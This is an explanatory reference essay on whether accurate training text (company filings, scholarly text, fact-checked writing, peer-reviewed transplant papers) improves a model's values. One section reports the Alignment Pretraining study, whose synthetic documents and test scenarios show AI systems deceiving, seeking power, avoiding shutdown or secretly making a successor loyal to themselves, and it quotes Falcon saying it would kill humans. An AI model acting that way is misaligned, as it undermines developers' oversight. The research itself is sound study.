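Text that looks edited may not be accurate, so text with a strong independent reason to be accurate would test the inference better. *BeanCounter* (Wang and Levy, 2024) provides the best candidate, a collection of 159 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as annual reports and credit agreements. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the disclosures, and people harmed by false statements can seek compensation. Wang and Levy also moved filings by companies known to have committed fraud into a separate collection.

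They then looked for sentences containing terms for groups of people, such as "female", "Chinese" or "Catholic", and compared them with an equal number of C4 sentences containing the same terms. For the five most common terms in each of five categories, the average toxicity score was at least 59% lower in the filings. Because each comparison used the same term, the difference does not simply reflect how rarely companies mention these groups.

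They then trained two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, further on a billion tokens of the filings. The share of toxic continuations fell from 5.8% to 3.9% for Pythia, a relative reduction of 33%, and from 2.2% to 1.8% for Phi, a relative reduction of 18%. The average toxicity score fell less, by 14% for Pythia and under 2% for Phi.

So text that is probably more accurate than the web was less toxic, and it made two models less toxic. We would expect this if accurate text expresses better values, but the evidence has gaps. Wang and Levy inferred the accuracy of the filings from the law and did not check a sample of claims. They warn that a filing can comply with the rules and still mislead, and that a fraud like Enron's can produce filings that are entirely false.

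They also compared each model only with the version before this training, not with a copy trained further on other polite text, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with accuracy. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents chosen for their low toxicity scores, without regard to accuracy. The share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Wang and Levy themselves suggest that their models may have learned from civil exchanges between companies and shareholders, or from ethics policies that explain what employees must not do, and neither explanation requires the filings to be accurate.

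### Scholarly and textbook-like text

Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022, is the best-known attempt to build a model mostly from scholarly text. According to Longpre and colleagues, 84% of its training text was academic, and its builders excluded papers from journals with certain keywords or a low impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal). Impact factor may reflect how carefully a journal selects papers, but it doesn't measure the values those papers express.

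Longpre and colleagues' own experiment tests this more directly. If scholarly text made models less toxic, removing it should have made them more toxic. Removing the academic papers, which were 13% of the Pile, changed toxic generation by −1.2%, and removing the biomedical articles, another 15%, changed it by −0.2%. Both changes are too small to mean much, so scholarly writing seems to have had little effect either way, at least in a mixture with plenty of other text.

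Li, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) make more favourable claims for textbook-like text in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They trained phi-1.5, one of the two models that Wang and Levy later used, almost entirely on text that other language models had written in the style of a textbook. They then wrote 86 prompts to provoke toxic answers and graded the results by hand. Phi-1.5 passed on 47 and failed on 34. Of two larger models trained on web text, Llama 2 failed on 54 and Falcon on 50, and each passed on fewer than 20. Many of their other answers showed only that they had not understood the prompt.

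Li and colleagues credit the absence of web text, and they may be right. But some of the training text came from Microsoft's earlier phi-1 project, for which Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, had generated textbooks and exercises with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Published textbooks played no direct part. OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give acceptable answers, and phi-1.5 may have learned some of this behaviour from its text. Li and colleagues also report that phi-1.5 makes up facts, so a textbook style doesn't guarantee accuracy.

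The main example in the phi-1.5 report is also less clear than it first appears. The report compares how models continued a sentence about what they would do on becoming self-aware. Falcon wrote that it would try to kill all humans, whereas phi-1.5 wrote about understanding other people's minds. But Llama 2, which was also trained on web text, wrote only that it would try to work out what it was.

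*RealToxicityPrompts* also hints at a link between unreliable news and toxicity. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five of the unmodified models they tested to write something extremely toxic. At least 10% of these prompts came from factually unreliable news sites or from forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. The forums might account for much of that figure, so it is weak evidence about accuracy. Some association would not be surprising, though, because a site that invents stories about immigrants is likely to insult them too.

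### What a toxicity score leaves out

Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its builders trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective is therefore better suited to moderating a comment section, where one abusive person can drive everybody else away, than to testing whether a document's moral judgements are sound.

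Consider three invented sentences about a chemical company:

- "We dismissed the employees who reported the leak, which reduced our legal exposure."
- "Firing people for reporting that damn leak was a disgusting thing to do."
- "Net revenue rose 4% in the third quarter."

A classifier that detects rudeness would probably give the second sentence the highest toxicity score, although it is the only one that condemns the firings. The first sentence describes punishing whistleblowers as a saving, but politely. The third has no moral content. A low average score could come from a collection of sentences like the first or the third, or from one of decent and courteous moral judgements.

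Classifiers of this kind also rely heavily on particular words. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that these classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 passages written by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 passages, and the correlation between their judgements and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Tests of toxic generation depend on how accurate the scores are for model-written text.

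### Politeness or silence?

The low toxicity of company filings could reflect good values, a lack of occasion to express bad ones, or both. Wang and Levy read some of the sentences that scored highest for toxicity in C4 and in the filings. The C4 sentences tended to attack particular groups, while those from the filings tended to concern animal breeding, diseases that affect some groups more than others, the plots of films seeking funding, and examples of conduct that a company's ethics policy forbids.

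This is evidence in favour of the filings, which seem to contain less open contempt for groups. It also shows a weakness in the score. An ethics policy is one of the few places where a company explicitly discusses right and wrong, but a passage telling employees not to use a slur can itself look toxic.

Much of the rest is probably because the filings rarely mention the groups in question. Only 0.3% of filings contain any of the terms for sexual orientation. About 10% contain a term for gender or sex, and by far the most common are "masculine" and "feminine", which each appear in about 68% of those filings. Such similar figures suggest a standard contract clause saying that words in the masculine gender include the feminine. A sentence like this would score close to zero without expressing any attitude to women or men. Matching sentences by the terms they contain, as Wang and Levy did, partly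 corrects for filings that don't mention a group, but not for terms that appear as part of a legal formula.

Text that makes few moral judgements can look morally reliable when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 sentences from company filings include 20 moral judgements, of which 10 are callous but polite. Another 1,000 from a web forum include 300, of which 30 are objectionable and abusive. The filings have a lower toxicity score and fewer objectionable sentences, but half of their moral judgements are bad, compared with a tenth of the forum's. A builder who only wants to limit a model's exposure to objectionable text should prefer the filings, but one who wants the model to learn sound moral judgement might do better with the forum.

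To distinguish these cases, researchers would need readers to pick out the sentences that take a moral position and then judge those positions against a standard such as the short list of wrongs that nearly everyone condemns. Neither Wang and Levy nor Longpre and colleagues did this, so their toxicity results, though good evidence about abuse, are much weaker evidence about moral reliability.

### Does quality filtering have a future?

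Model builders may eventually stop filtering for quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times. The smallest models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved some of the larger models.

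The researchers project that filtering Common Crawl will remain better than using all of it until training runs reach around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest runs so far.

Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more harm than gibberish, because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that claim. In a brief check, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model decide whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. They found an average of 2.8 supporting and 0.23 contradicting documents for medical genetics, and 5.9 supporting and no contradicting documents for world religions.

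Unfiltered web text therefore seems fairly accurate on these subjects, at least when it takes a side, but Common Crawl also contains an enormous amount of toxic text. Mohri and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text and answered questions but did not measure the models' toxicity, so their case against filters does not extend to toxicity filters.

### Choosing text for what it says about conduct

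Developers who want training text to improve a model's conduct can select or write text about conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tried this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. It tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly when it acts as an AI assistant.

They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% of documents that language models had written for the experiment. One model's added documents showed AI systems deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding shutdown, while the other's showed AI systems behaving well when faced with the same temptations. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

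The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option (one that put the AI's own goals ahead of what its developers wanted). In one scenario, an AI designing its successor had to choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to its own. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

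| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The "ordinary" text came from DCLM, the filtered dataset from the previous section, yet the model trained on it chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so this isn't evidence of a strong bad tendency, but quality filtering had not given the model a reliable preference for the acceptable option. Adding text about good conduct did produce that preference, even though language models had made up the documents and some of them were openly fiction.

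Removing discussion of AI also helped, but much less than adding good examples. In many of those examples, an AI considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it. A model that has never read about such choices has no examples to imitate, which is another reason to doubt that leaving a subject out of training text amounts to teaching good values.

The advantage remained after fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. However, the good examples lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

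However, choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation, and these models are far less capable than the leading ones. The added documents also addressed the same kinds of dilemma as the test, so the results do not show that the models acquired better values on other subjects. The good examples did not prevent fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material from making a model broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers to many unrelated questions.

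## Fact-checking and the moral claims it leaves alone

None of the quality filters described so far tests whether a statement is true. Fact-checkers do, so their work is a good place to look for evidence on whether checking a text for accuracy also improves the values it expresses.

People use "fact-checking" for two jobs. At a magazine, a checker goes through an article before publication and the writer corrects it. At organisations such as PolitiFact, an American website started in 2007, journalists check what politicians and others have said publicly and publish a verdict. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies organisations that check public claims, distinguishes between the two. IFCN's *What you should know before applying* mentions a 2018 applicant that had no distinct fact-checking operation and instead submitted its policy for checking its own articles. The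 difference matters here because only magazine fact-checking changes the original text.

### From claim to verdict

A magazine checker typically marks every statement in a draft that could be wrong, from the spelling of a name to the size of a crowd. The checker asks the writer for notes and recordings, looks up documents, and phones the people in the article to confirm what they said and did. The writer and editor then fix any errors. If the draft says that a heartless landlord evicted nine families in December, the checker confirms who evicted the families, how many there were and when it happened, but usually leaves the word "heartless" to the editor or the lawyers.

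PolitiFact has published its procedure in more detail, first under its founding editor, Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, and later in PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff look for claims in speeches, transcripts, advertisements and social media posts.
2. They decide which ones to check. The first question is whether the statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable", and the rules add: "We don't check opinions". Staff also consider whether the statement is significant, whether people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true.
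3. A reporter researches the claim. PolitiFact's checklist includes contacting the speaker, searching earlier fact-checks and databases, and consulting experts. The burden of proof is on whoever made the claim.
4. The reporter recommends one of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and three editors vote on it. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, they discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it is open to another reading, and how PolitiFact has handled similar statements before. Two votes decide the matter.

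The second step removes most moral claims before anyone does any research. *How does the Full Fact team choose what to fact check?* (Full Fact, 2025) describes the same step at the British fact-checking charity, whose staff sometimes find that an apparently factual claim is an opinion, which they cannot check.

The network's rules also restrict what fact-checkers may say about values. Under IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, a certified organisation may not advocate for or against any policy, except on transparency and accuracy in public debate. It must also make clear to readers what is not fact-checkable. These rules are sensible for fact-checkers who want both sides of politics to trust them, but they also mean that a fact-checker who leaves a cruel opinion unchallenged has done the job properly.

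### A hostile paragraph, before and after

Suppose a local columnist files this paragraph about the Orrin families, an invented minority in an invented town:

> The Orrin families are parasites. Six in ten of them live on benefits, and only three in ten of their children finish school. This town owes them nothing.

The checker calls the benefits office and learns that the first figure should be two in ten. The school figure is right. The columnist grumbles and makes the correction:

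> The Orrin families are parasites. Two in ten of them live on benefits, and only three in ten of their children finish school. This town owes them nothing.

Every figure in the paragraph is now accurate. The insult and the conclusion are the same as before, though the columnist has less evidence for them. An editor may notice that "parasites" looks odd beside "two in ten" and cut the word, but that is a separate decision, which fact-checking doesn't require.

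If an organisation like PolitiFact had checked the column after publication, the original would probably have stayed as it was. The organisation would have rated the benefits claim "False" in a separate article and given no rating to the claim that the town owes these families nothing.

A good checker might also ask what the school figure leaves out. PolitiFact gives "Half True" to statements that are partly accurate but omit important details or take things out of context. Suppose the figure is also three in ten for other poor families in the town. Adding this would remove the suggestion that there is something wrong with the Orrin families in particular, and would weaken the columnist's case more than correcting the benefits figure did. Such context is probably the most that checking can add here, and it is still information about school results.

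The columnist also relies on a moral premise, perhaps that a town owes nothing to people who live on benefits, and nobody checks it. If the figure of six in ten had been correct, the whole paragraph would have passed the fact-check.

Checking can also weaken a decent argument. A reader might reply that the town should respect the Orrin families because they give more to the local hospital than anyone else. If the hospital's accounts show otherwise, the checker has to remove that claim too. Removing false premises therefore improves the moral content of a body of text only if objectionable conclusions depend on false claims more often than decent ones do. That may well be true of hostility towards minorities, which often comes with invented or exaggerated figures. But a hostile writer whose false figure is removed may find a true one to replace it.

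### Do people change their views when the figures change?

If hostile views rest on false figures, correcting the figures should soften the views. Several experiments have tested this on readers, mostly with claims about immigration.

Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, used statements by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate in the 2017 French presidential election. That March, a month before the first round, they surveyed 2,480 people of voting age in five regions where her party was strong. They randomly assigned people to read quotations from Le Pen, official figures on the same subjects, the quotations followed by the figures, or, in the control group, nothing.

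In one quotation, Le Pen said that 99% of the migrants she had seen in pictures were men, and that men who leave their families behind are coming for money rather than fleeing persecution. According to official figures, 58% of those crossing the Mediterranean in 2015 were men, 17% were women and 25% were children. In another quotation, she said that only 5% of foreigners arriving in France had a work contract, and that the nation was taking care of the other 95%. According to the French statistics office, 44.9% of immigrants were working, compared with 51.1% of the rest of the population.

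The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points where there is a number.

| | Le Pen's quotations | Quotations and official figures | Official figures alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the figures | Less accurate | More accurate | More accurate |
| Thinks refugees come for economic reasons | +13 | +7 | No significant change |
| Agrees with Le Pen on immigration | +5 | No significant change | No significant change |
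| Intends to vote for Le Pen | +5 | +5 | No fall |

People learned the official figures and trusted them more than Le Pen's, but those who read her quotations became more likely to say they would vote for her, whether or not they also saw the correction. Barrera and colleagues think the main reason is that any text about immigration, true or false, makes the subject seem more important, which helps a candidate who opposes immigration. The official figures alone raised her support by 5 points among people who had initially overestimated unemployment among immigrants, which is evidence for this explanation.

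Their summary, that fact-checking does not affect policy conclusions, seems a little too strong. The correction roughly halved the effect of the quotations on beliefs about why refugees come, a statistically significant difference. This belief is the one most directly connected to the false figure about men, so correcting the figure partly weakened the conclusion that rested on it. However, why refugees come is itself a factual question, and the survey did not ask what France owes people who come for economic reasons.

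Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In the first, about 4,200 people in two samples read either an article about birdwatching or a news article in which Donald Trump described a country suffering from rising crime. Some versions of the Trump article added official statistics showing a long fall in crime, and others added both the statistics and his campaign chairman's dismissal of them.

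Trump's supporters rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a larger increase. In one sample, their average rating was 4.17 without the correction, 3.31 with it, and 3.62 when the campaign chairman disputed the statistics, so his denial undid less than half of the correction's effect. The correction had no statistically significant effect on how favourably supporters viewed Trump. Their ratings of him fell by an estimated 0.10 and 0.21 points in the two samples, also on a five-point scale, but the margins of error include a fall of almost half a point.

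In the second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked people to watch the first presidential debate and surveyed them as soon as it ended. Everyone read Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and a random half also read that unemployment in both states had fallen. The correction again made Trump's supporters more accurate. Five days later they were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate, but their voting intentions had hardly changed.

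This is a weak test of whether corrections change moral views, because people choose a candidate for many reasons. Somebody can accept that crime has fallen and still prefer Trump because of his position on taxes or abortion, or because they dislike his opponent. But the result is typical. In a review of earlier research, Coppock et al. (2023) conclude that fact-checks reliably make beliefs more accurate, but their effects on attitudes towards the politician or group concerned are "minuscule at best".

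Attitudes to a group are closer to moral content, and two sets of American experiments measured them directly. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments conducted over 11 years. Non-Hispanic Americans tended to overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. Giving them the right number made their estimates more accurate but did little to change their attitudes to immigration.

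Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, had more success. In two online experiments, they gave half of the participants five statistics about the number of immigrants and their characteristics, including how many are unemployed or in prison. This group had more positive attitudes towards legal immigrants. The change was largest among Republicans and others who started out more hostile, and in the second experiment it was still present a month later.

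The difference between the two results makes sense if corrections reduce hostility by removing beliefs that support it. Few people dislike immigrants because they think there are 40 million of them rather than 20 million. Believing that immigrants tend to be criminals is a more direct reason for hostility, so learning that few are in prison should do more to reduce it. This explanation does not fully fit the French result, because the French figures also described what immigrants are like. But some of those figures were unfavourable. Unemployment among immigrants was 18.1%, twice the rate for everyone else, and accurate information can reduce hostility only where it is more favourable than what people believed.

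So there is some support for the idea that removing false premises improves values, at least for hostile attitudes that depend on a particular mistake. Barrera and colleagues also cite an American experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues (2015), in which information about income inequality strongly affected support for the estate tax. But in most of these experiments, people's knowledge improved much more than their attitudes did.

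### Readers' attitudes and the values in a text

All of these experiments measured effects on readers. The inference from accurate text to good values is about what a text expresses, which could change more or less than readers' attitudes do. A reader may reject a whole argument after seeing one false figure in it. The corrected column about the Orrin families still contains its whole argument, and a language model trained on it would learn from the correct benefits figure and the same insult.

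The French experiment comes closest to the magazine case, but it lacks the group that would matter most, people who read Le Pen's arguments with the correct figures in place of her own. That is roughly the text a magazine checker would have produced. It might read, "58% of them are men. Men who leave their families behind are not fleeing persecution." The experiment therefore doesn't show whether her conclusion still persuades people in that form.

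A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could collect a few hundred drafts from a magazine, along with the versions its checkers approved, and ask readers to identify and assess the moral judgements without telling them which versions had been checked. They could then count how many objectionable judgements the checkers had removed, softened or left alone. None of the experiments above did this. The written rules suggest that checkers would leave most of them alone, but rules are an imperfect guide to what people do. A checker who has spent a week on the phone to the Orrin families, for example, might well object to the word "parasites".

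### Can checkers keep facts and values apart?

Some critics think fact-checkers make more judgements than their rules provide for. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers treat political facts as unambiguous when many are open to interpretation. They objected, for example, to giving a single rating to a statement that contains several claims, and to rating predictions before the outcome was known. If they are right, a rating of "False" sometimes means only that the checker interprets the facts differently from the politician.

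In 2012 PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim by Rick Perry, then a Republican presidential candidate, that Barack Obama "is a socialist". If a socialist is someone who wants the state to own the main industries, the claim is factual, and a checker can test it against what Obama proposed. If Perry meant that Obama wanted far too much government, he was expressing an opinion, and under its own rules PolitiFact should not have rated it. The checker has to choose a reading before research can settle whether the claim is true.

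Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own material. In his convention speech, Trump spoke of an "epidemic" of violent crime but did not directly say that crime had risen. The fact-checkers responded to what listeners were likely to infer. This seems reasonable, since a politician can mislead people without saying anything false, but it requires fact-checkers to judge what listeners will infer.

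One of the French corrections goes further and answers a moral claim with a statistic. Le Pen had argued that refugees should fight for their country instead of fleeing, as many French people did in the Second World War. The reply was that 8 million French civilians, a quarter of the population, fled south in 1940. This figure makes the comparison with wartime France less flattering, and anyone who doesn't blame those civilians will find it harder to blame refugees. But it does not show that refugees are right to flee, and a stern reader could decide that the French of 1940 should also have stayed and fought.

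In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that the practices Uscinski and Butler criticised were less widespread than they had suggested, and that fact-checkers who examine the same claim usually reach similar verdicts. This consistency is good evidence that the verdicts are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are free of values, because journalists with similar training may share a view of what "socialist" means.

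Neither side of this dispute gives much reason to infer good values from accurate text. If Amazeen is right, fact-checkers mostly follow their rules and leave moral claims unexamined. If Uscinski and Butler are right, fact-checking does introduce some of the checkers' own values, but the procedure doesn't test whether those values are good.

The choice of what to check is harder to defend as value-free. A hundred accurate articles about people who exaggerate crime by immigrants would leave readers with a very different impression from a hundred equally accurate ones about people who play it down. Under the IFCN's code, members should choose claims mainly by reach and importance and not concentrate unduly on one side, but somebody still has to decide what is important.

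Critics of PolitiFact often support this complaint by counting its ratings of each party. A column in The Inter-Mountain (2025), a local newspaper, objected that the site had rated 68 claims by Republicans and only 23 by Democrats in the first five months of 2025. PolitiFact says it tries to check both parties "without keeping count", and that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. The totals alone don't show bias, because an unbiased checker would also produce unequal totals if one party made more checkable and doubtful claims. A critic would also need to know how many such claims each party made.

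Some fact-checkers openly use a moral criterion. Full Fact, for example, considers how much harm a claim might do to the public or to specific groups. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) sets out a more formal model, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. They ask whether the claim, if believed, would give people a substantially false understanding of the facts, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and the motive to act on it. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. One was enough for the armed attack on the Washington restaurant at the centre of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, while a damaging boycott takes thousands.

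Defining harm involves a value judgement. Cunliffe-Jones counts verifiable injuries as harm, such as illness, violence, distorted public policy and damage to businesses, but not a passing emotional reaction. Someone else might give more weight to humiliation. He also says it is challenging to get different people to apply the model consistently.

A checker using this model might well pick the column about the Orrin families over a politician's slip about the trade deficit, especially if the families had already been threatened. That would be a decent reason to choose it. But the checker would still ask first whether the column's claims were false. If six in ten of the families really did live on benefits, and the school figure was accurate in context, the checker would record no potential for harm *as misinformation* and move on to something else.

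## Peer review and transplant research without documented donor consent

Fact-checkers leave moral claims alone partly because their rules require it, whereas academic journals expect authors to meet ethical standards as well as scientific ones. Yet for years, peer-reviewed journals published papers on organ transplants in China without establishing whether the donors had agreed to give their organs. Chinese officials have themselves said that most organs transplanted in the country at the time came from prisoners.

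### What reviewers and journals check

A journal editor who thinks a submitted manuscript is promising usually sends it to two or three specialists in the field. These reviewers judge whether the method could answer the question, whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and whether the findings are new, though some journals, including PLOS ONE, do not assess novelty. The reviewers then recommend accepting, revising or rejecting the paper, and the editor decides. Reviewers normally work from the manuscript alone, without repeating the experiments or visiting the hospital.

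Medical journals add some moral requirements. An ethics committee must have approved the study, and the participants must have given informed consent, meaning they agreed to take part after learning what it involved. Several transplant journals also refuse research that used organs from executed prisoners. A person awaiting execution cannot consent freely. Rogers and Robertson point out in *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?* (The Medical Republic) that China's police and courts also lack safeguards against wrongful conviction.

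Bramstedt and Xu (2019), in *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China*, read the instructions for authors at 11 Chinese medical journals that had published work by people implicated in an investigation of organ harvesting. All 11 required authors to submit honest data, up from three in 2008. Ten required ethics approval and informed consent for research, up from two. None specifically prohibited data from unethical organ donation, although Bramstedt and Xu had called for such a rule in their earlier study.

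Nine of the 11 journals were listed in MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical journals, and a builder choosing training text might reasonably treat that as a mark of quality. Bramstedt and Xu examined only the journals' written rules and left the question of whether the journals followed them for a later study.

### A review of 445 papers

Rogers, Robertson and colleagues (2019) conducted the largest study of how journals applied such standards, *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources*. They searched three databases for research on heart, liver or lung recipients in mainland China, published in English-language, peer-reviewed journals between January 2000 and April 2017. They found 445 papers covering 85,477 transplants and recorded what each reported about the organs, the donors' consent and ethics approval.

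| | Reported | Not reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether organs came from executed prisoners | 33 | 412 (92.5%) |
| Donors' consent | 6 | 439 (99%) |
| Ethics committee approval | 324 (73%) | 121 |

Since only six papers mentioned donors' consent, at least 318 must have reported ethics approval without mentioning it. This can happen because a study of how patients fare after a liver transplant enrols the recipients, so an ethics committee asks about the risks to them and whether they agreed to take part. The donor is usually dead before the study begins and is not a participant. The committee can therefore complete its usual review without asking how the hospital obtained the liver.

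Some authors denied that any of the transplanted organs came from prisoners, but Rogers and colleagues found reason to doubt this denial in 19 papers. These papers included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China began a pilot programme for voluntary donation after death.

Official figures make the denials implausible. *Execution by organ procurement* (Robertson and Lavee, 2022) cites three official sources for the total number of voluntary donors in China up to 2009, which was either 120 or 130. If each gave three organs, there were at most 390 for the whole country, but the 19 papers describe 2,688 transplants, about seven times as many. The comparison is rough, because some patients may appear in more than one paper and a living relative can donate part of a liver. But double counting and living donors would have to account for most of the transplants, even if every voluntary donor's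 organs had gone to patients in these papers.

### What was missing and what was inferred

The review directly established that information was missing from the papers, which anyone can check by reading them. This shows that reviewers and editors accepted hundreds of papers without requiring authors to state where the organs came from.

The review covered only research from China, so its 99% figure doesn't show that these authors were unusually secretive. Authors in Spain or Canada may also fail to mention donors' consent, since readers assume that the national donation system obtained it. A comparison with papers from such countries would show how much of the 99% is the custom of the field. The custom is harder to excuse in research from China, because readers had no such system there to rely on.

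The claim that the organs came from prisoners is an inference, and its strength depends on when the transplants took place. According to Robertson and Lavee, the head of China's transplant sector wrote in 2007 that effectively 95% of transplants used prisoners' organs. If a hospital's organs were a random sample of the national supply, the chance that none of five transplants involved a prisoner would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The organs were not a random sample, because China had no national allocation system that citizens could use until 2014, and some hospitals may have relied on living donors much more than others. Still, the inference is very strong for a typical paper on transplants from dead donors in 2005.

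It is weaker for later transplants. Voluntary donation grew after 2010. *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* (2026) recounts that officials announced in December 2014 that hospitals would stop using executed prisoners' organs from 1 January 2015. Whether they stopped is disputed. The British Medical Association's magazine feature *At what price?* describes an allegation, which Chinese doctors deny, that China has fabricated its transplant figures since 2015.

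Some critics go further and say that the donors included prisoners of conscience, killed for their organs. In their article for a general audience, Rogers and Robertson called this possible but "not verifiable in any particular case". By 2025 Rogers was stating as fact that the organs in some papers "came from non-consenting prisoners of conscience". The earlier wording fits the evidence from the 445 papers better, since a paper that omits the source of an organ cannot show whether the donor was a prisoner of conscience.

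Rogers also chairs the advisory committee of the International Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China (ETAC), a campaign group that Robertson has advised as a volunteer. These ties are a reason to check their work carefully, but the most important figures for the period before 2010 come from Chinese officials, who had no obvious motive to exaggerate the use of prisoners.

### How journals responded

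In an earlier case, in 2017, *Liver International* retracted a study of 563 operations performed between 2010 and 2014 at a hospital affiliated with Zhejiang University. Rogers had written to the journal arguing that one hospital could not have performed so many with voluntary donors alone. According to VOL.AT's *Verdacht*, an Austrian news report, two authors assured the editor that no organs came from executed prisoners, but the institution would not provide evidence of this.

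The 2019 review led to more retractions. PLOS ONE and *Transplantation* issued the first fifteen, according to ETAC's *Fifteen science papers retracted over suspicion authors used organs harvested from prisoners*. PLOS ONE's editors wrote to authors asking where the organs came from, how the donors had died, and whether there were documents proving consent and ethics approval.

In a July 2019 *Retraction*, the editors withdrew a paper on cancers that developed after liver transplants. The authors insisted that all the organs were voluntary donations, but they supplied no consent forms and did not clarify whether any donors were prisoners. The corresponding author said all the authors disagreed with the retraction.

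A *Retraction* of August 2019 withdrew a paper on predicting how long liver recipients would survive. The authors had stated in the paper that no organs came from executed prisoners and that every donor or family gave written consent. When the editors asked for proof, the authors provided none. They also confirmed that the data and laboratory records behind the results were no longer available, and the corresponding author apologised and asked to withdraw the paper.

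For a study of hepatitis C, the researchers did send consent forms for organ donors and a document showing ethics approval. The editors noted in a *Retraction* of November 2019 that the approval was dated after the researchers had started recruiting patients. The first author also argued that the team had taken no part in organ donation or surgery and had studied only the recipients. That may have been true, and it illustrates how a donor can fall outside everyone's responsibility when surgeons treat the recipient, researchers study the recipient and reviewers read only about the recipient.

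The editors retracted these papers because the authors could not document that the organs came from anyone other than prisoners. It is sensible for journals to require this documentation, since only the authors and their hospitals could settle the matter, but the retractions do not establish that any particular organ came from a prisoner.

The notices also give some support to the idea, from the start of this reference, that accuracy and decency can have a common cause. The data for the survival paper no longer existed, and questions about the cancer paper's data went unanswered. The editors found the same lack of data behind two more papers, according to a *Retraction* of 5 September 2019 and another of 6 September. Poor record-keeping at a hospital may explain both the missing consent forms and the missing data. But many scientists cannot produce the data behind a paper that is several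 years old, and the editors did not compare these papers with others, so four cases are weak evidence of a general pattern.

### Six years later, and seven

Most of the 445 papers remain in the literature. Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025) reports that 44, or about a tenth, had been retracted by October 2025. At least 17 others still carried an "expression of concern" from 2019 or 2020, a warning that editors attach while they investigate.

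Thirteen of the retractions in 2025 cited the review. Eight came on a single day from one liver journal published by Elsevier, and the rest came from four journals published by Karger. In every case the authors had failed to answer the journal's questions. Rogers thought the increase might be due to Simone Francis, a volunteer at ETAC who had emailed each of the 173 journals named in the review. Rogers and her colleagues had not followed up with the journals themselves. An Elsevier representative told Retraction Watch that the company first learned of the issue in August 2023, more than four years after the review appeared.

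The retractions continued in August 2026, when the journal *Molecular Oncology* withdrew a 2012 paper on liver cancer that recurs after a transplant. The patients had their operations between 2002 and 2007. The authors had reported approval from two hospitals' ethics committees and informed consent from the patients. They had said nothing about the donors and did not reply when the publisher asked.

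The paper also contained duplicated data. In April 2017 a commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research, pointed out that two graphs were identical although they were supposed to show different molecules. The editors later found more overlaps. Reviewers in 2012 had missed both the duplication and the undocumented source of organs, and the paper stood for nine years after the first public complaint about its graphs. Reviewers often miss such problems, whether factual or moral, and a journal may do little until someone outside it presses it to act.

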